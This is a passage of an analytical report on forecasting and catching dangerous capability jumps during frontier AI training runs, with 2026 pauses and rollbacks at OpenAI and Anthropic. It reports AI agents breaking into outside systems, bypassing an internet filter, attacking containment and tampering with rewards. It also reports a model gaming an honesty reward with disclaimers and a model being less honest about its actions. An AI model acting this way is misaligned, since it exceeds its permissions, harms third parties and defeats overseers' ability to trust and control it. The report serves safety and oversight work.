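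Fine-tuning is the hardest case to classify, but comparing checkpoints helps. If the same fine-tuning fails on one checkpoint and succeeds on a later one, the training run changed something between the two. A developer can use that change as a warning without knowing whether the fine-tuning revealed an existing ability or finished developing a partial one.

### Fine-tuning as a look ahead

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this observation to make a forecast. They took models that did no better than chance on a task when given a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned them on that task. Some began to succeed. Scores still stayed flat and then rose, but the rise began in weaker models, meaning those with a higher pretraining loss. With more fine-tuning data, it began in even weaker ones.

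They described each curve with two straight lines:

score = floor + slope × max(E − pretraining loss, 0)

The score stays at the floor until the pretraining loss falls below E, the point of emergence. The position of that point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fitted k, α and C to many fine-tuning runs. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

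Suppose the rise begins at a loss of 2.20 with 8,000 examples, 2.12 with 1,000 and 2.04 with 125. Each eightfold cut in data lowers the loss at which the rise begins by 0.08, so with eight examples it would begin at about 1.93. A developer whose run has reached a loss of 2.00 would still see no ability with ordinary prompts, but could expect it to appear after the loss fell by another 0.07.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and tested the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how far ahead, in training compute, the method could forecast success. It could do so 4.3 times ahead on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 3.9 times ahead on school-level maths, but only 1.9 and 2.3 times ahead on common-sense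 questions and judgements of grammar, respectively.

The method suits a live run because the checkpoints can come from that run. A developer would fine-tune copies of each new checkpoint on different amounts of data, update the forecast, and use the expected loss curve to convert the predicted loss into a date. Compute within a run grows in proportion to the tokens processed. If the published figures also held within a run, a jump on day 60 would become predictable between about day 14 and day 32, far earlier than Howe's alarm allowed in the induction runs. But those figures compare smaller models with larger ones, so the lead within a single run could differ.

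An error of 0.1 in the loss also translates into a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to difficult programming problems that every LLaMA 2 model failed, including the one with 70 billion weights. They predicted success at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they converted to roughly 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in the number of weights. There is no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

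Larger models were known to master all four benchmarks, so the study doesn't show how often the method would predict an ability that never comes. The researchers also compared versions of their formula on the same benchmarks, which may make the chosen version look somewhat better than it is. Someone still has to name the ability and collect examples of it, and even the smallest useful sets often contain a few hundred. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to work less well for agents that must combine many skills.

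The fine-tuned copies are informative even when the forecast is wrong, because if a few hundred examples are enough to make a checkpoint dangerous, anyone who can fine-tune the model could make it dangerous too.

### A margin for later gains

Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measured capability as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures start below the level considered dangerous. Their compute-equivalent gain metric can be used to estimate how large the buffer should be.

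Suppose a model, tested with today's techniques, would become dangerous on day 60 of its run. If later techniques are worth a factor of G in training compute, a checkpoint from day 60/G could eventually reach the same level. The last column below assumes that "dangerous" means a success rate of 50%, and that the ability grows gradually, with the odds of success rising ninefold for every tenfold increase in compute:

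| Later gain (G) | Last safe day | Success rate on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 34% |
| 5 | 12 | 18% |
| 10 | 6 | 10% |
| 30 | 2 | 4% |

In 2023, Anthropic counted a task in its dangerous-capability tests as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. Under these assumptions, that threshold would allow for a tenfold gain. With a thirtyfold gain, the limit would come so early in the run that the developer would in effect be deciding whether to start it.

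If the ability jumps, a lower pass mark hardly helps, because the success rate is close to zero on day 6 and may still be on day 59. The developer would need a forecast that reaches further ahead than the margin. Fine-tuning could reveal the coming jump around day 14 at the earliest. That would leave 16 days before the limit on day 30 if the margin is 2. Most of the techniques surveyed in 2023 exceeded a margin of 5, and at that margin the limit on day 12 would already have passed.

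Testing with the best known techniques reduces the margin, because it then has to cover only the gains still to come. If all techniques together will eventually give a 20-fold gain and those in the developer's tests already give a 5-fold gain, the margin has to cover a factor of 4. Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques for the same task have diminishing returns, in which case multiplying their separate gains would overstate the total. The calculation also treats a checkpoint as equal to a finished model trained with the same compute, which is only approximately true.

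### Techniques nobody has invented

The developer doesn't know G, and past experience is a poor guide to it. The 2023 survey included step-by-step prompting and models fine-tuned to check answers, but not the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1 the following year. A developer who had tested a model with every technique in the survey would still have missed a gain that Epoch AI later put at around tenfold. A failed test therefore shows only that the techniques tried were not enough, not that the system lacks the capability.

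Some of the new techniques may come from the model itself. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own programs for each game. In one maze game, it began with a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes holding a model fixed and giving it progressively more freedom, from no tools to writing tools that it keeps for later rounds. Its hypothesis is that only letting the model write and keep tools can raise the limit of what the system solves while it is running. A brief run of a checkpoint with a fixed set of tools could not test for that.

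Developers can keep the final checkpoint and test it again whenever a promising technique appears. They can act on the result if they still control access to the model, for example by restricting certain uses or withdrawing it. Davidson and colleagues also suggest monitoring what customers send to the model and what it returns, which could reveal an improvement that somebody else has found. A developer that has published the weights can still repeat the tests but can't take back the copies.

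## Stopping a live frontier run: what happened in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped, undid or postponed frontier training and published some of their reasons. Neither company attributes any of these decisions to an internal sign that an ability was about to appear. Most of the decisions followed something a model had already done, and most concerned what the models were willing to do rather than their abilities.

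### Five ways to respond

The cheapest response to an alarm is to test more often. AISI reported an average cost of about $10 per attempt, so 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000 per checkpoint. Doing this every day of a 60-day run would cost $600,000, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier run. Staff time to read the results is harder to find.

Holding the run takes effect at once and loses no training, but it delays everything that depends on the run. Two idle weeks on a cluster the size of Olmo 3's would waste about 344,000 processor-hours, or 30% of what pretraining took, unless the developer gave the processors other work. A hold doesn't change the weights, so an ability that was about to form will still form when training resumes unless the developer has changed something.

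Going back to an earlier checkpoint discards all the training since then. As with a hold, continuing on the same data will probably produce the same result, so developers usually need to change the data as well. Finding the tasks that teach the unwanted behaviour can take weeks. The BERT experiments of Chen and colleagues also suggest that changing the training settings in the middle of a jump can do lasting damage.

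Finally, a developer can let training continue but restrict who uses the model inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed in ways existing tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended employees' access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Restricting access protects the company's ordinary systems but not the training run, where reinforcement learning may give the same model tools and thousands of attempts.

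### OpenAI's pause in August

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume.

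On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and because of preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

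The Astra case is the closest OpenAI came to stopping a run because of a checkpoint test. But the company doesn't specify which test raised the concern, which checkpoint it tested or how much the result contributed to the pause. Its next account, *Path to Astra* (2026), links the two-week pause only to the break-in, in which Astra played no part. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

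OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, when its new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It is unclear how much of the large run had taken place before then, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but in September wrote of restarting a run that it had paused.

The company also does not say how much the delay cost. It mentions substantial engineering work and "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that investigating the break-in had used $4 million to $15 million of computing, not counting the lost time.

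In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### An alarm that reads activations

After the break-in, OpenAI extended a monitoring system to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its strongest models use tools. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token it generates, much as a probe does. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the model's reasoning and actions.

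OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something concerning. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so it could continue for about an hour after detection. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute the monitored models use to generate output.

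OpenAI's system is a live alarm on a frontier model's internal activations, with a rule for what to do when it goes off. It looks for signs of misconduct in progress, such as unauthorized access or data theft. It could stop a model that was using a dangerous skill without permission, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it could detect the skill while it was still forming. OpenAI's post gives no miss or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't compare the system with Howe's or with Nghiem and colleagues' monitor.

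### The run stopped in September

The monitoring did not prevent another stop. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the wider pause to incidents during the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something agents had already done.

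OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, posted on 23 October, almost five weeks after the incident, discussed how to resume frontier training with stronger defences. Training may have restarted on a different date.

OpenAI decided in the same month not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and many readers confused that decision with this pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI describes the two as separate cases. Internal tests had found that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more willing to continue a task without asking for permission. OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for further reinforcement learning. In this case a behavioural test did give the warning, but only when the model was already a candidate for release.

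### Anthropic's rollback and paused environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the clearest example of a developer catching and undoing a problem during a run. In February, during reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environments (the tasks, tools and scoring programs) so the model wouldn't relearn these habits.

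A checkpoint from three days earlier did not show the behaviour, so the staff must have noticed it within about three days of its appearance. Anthropic had not detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training. In February, the company was still responding to the behaviour itself rather than to a precursor, but the behaviour was mild enough for the company to act before it did serious harm.

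In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Teams had been creating environments faster than reviewers could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which could teach it to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

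Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on flawed environments as false positives, which left those environments in training for longer.

To test how much these environments matter, the company trained a model on 80 of them that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that changing the data can prevent some misconduct, although training only on bad environments is an extreme case.

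Anthropic's other stop followed incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The company disclosed three of them on 30 July. It paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer version of the classifier. Anthropic doesn't give the exact dates or say how far the pause set back any particular model.

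### A delay without an incident

In November, Anthropic postponed a run before it began. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei writes that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He adds that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision.

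Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. Competition also makes it hard to promise a pause in advance. Anthropic once committed to pausing if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios.

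*Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can verify the new one. It notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October prospectus for investors. The article accepts that something probably moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. The same objection applies to most of the dates in this section, because they come from the companies.

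### Rules on testing during a run

Company policies have long included tests during training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that developers typically plan evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. How often to run them is a harder question.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was unusually precise about when to test. It required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), and another every three months to account for improvements such as fine-tuning. In a run at a steady pace, the fourfold rule leaves longer and longer gaps between tests. If the run lasts 60 days, a test on day 15 would satisfy the rule until day 60.

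Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They set these points themselves and may base them on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or other criteria.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

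According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines recommend using checkpoints from the run to attack the run's containment, so that staff can find and close the gaps. They also recommend that developers track whether the model recognises tests, block further progress if this passes set thresholds, and use monitors that can pause a run automatically. The recommendations are based on conditions and events, and do not set a timetable for testing abilities.

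In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside customers. These reviews can't catch a capability jump in the middle of the research stage unless someone also tests the model during that stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses legal duties in California and the EU, covers released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. A checkpoint halfway through a training run does not clearly belong to either category.

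### How fast a jump can a test catch?

The case for relying on checkpoint tests is that they measure the ability itself, so developers don't need to understand the mechanism or find a precursor. They can also use the same test on every model. If dangerous abilities take days or weeks to emerge, frequent tests should detect them as they develop. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the 2026 stops don't describe any dangerous ability that went from absent to strong between two closely spaced tests.

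Barez and colleagues disagree, arguing that such tests give limited assurance if an ability can appear within a short period of training. They also warn that behavioural safety measures can fail if a model behaves well only during training. They want developers to combine behavioural tests with measurements of the model's internals, although they acknowledge that almost all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective.

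Much of this disagreement comes down to arithmetic. An ability may become detectable just after the software has saved a checkpoint for testing. The developer then has to wait for the next checkpoint, for the test to finish and for somebody to decide. If training continues throughout, the shortest notice is

notice = rise time − (test interval + test duration + decision time)

The rise time runs from the moment the test could first detect the ability to the moment the ability becomes dangerous. Suppose the test takes 12 hours, like the evaluation round that Ettinger and colleagues describe, and the decision takes another 12. In the worst case, the developer gets this much notice:

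| Rise time | Test every week | Test every day | Test every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 7 days 14 hours too late | 38 hours too late | 20 hours too late |
| 3 days | 5 days too late | 24 hours | 42 hours |
| 10 days | 2 days | 8 days | 8 days 18 hours |

The ten-hour figure comes from the jumps that Baherwani and colleagues saw between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints. These took place within 0.7% of the run, equivalent to about ten hours of a 60-day run. The jumps were in elementary skills in small models, and nobody knows whether the abilities that worry developers can rise as quickly.

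Testing more often isn't enough for a ten-hour rise, because even with continuous testing, the test and the decision together would take 24 hours. Pausing the run during each test would solve this, because the weights don't change while the run is stopped. But a 12-hour pause after every eight hours of training would stretch a 60-day run to 150 days.

A shorter test is more practical. If a one-hour screening test ran every six hours and software paused the run automatically after a bad result, the delay would be at most seven hours, which leaves three hours of notice. The developer could then run the full test with training stopped. This only works if the short test is sensitive enough. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts in a test, but almost no chance of failing all 1,000 in a longer one. A test with few attempts therefore shortens the rise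 time, because the ability has to become stronger before the test can detect it.

If Howe's proportional rule held for a jump late in a frontier run, an internal alarm could give days of extra notice, but only for an ability whose precursor someone had already identified.

### Tests that nobody had written

The equation assumes that the developer has a test for the ability or behaviour. In the summer of 2026, developers often had no such test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of trials. At that rate, five trials would have had a 98% chance of revealing the problem, so the test would not have needed to be large or frequent.

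Anthropic's pre-release checks had a similar gap. They gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, according to the company's later assessment of its own incidents. Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, although Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts behaviour outside it.

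The same assessment also describes a warning sign that went unnoticed at Anthropic for at least six months. In January 2026, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during an evaluation, and the evidence was in the transcripts. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident because it left out some runs with internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe, but it came long after a warning from that checkpoint could have influenced the model's training.
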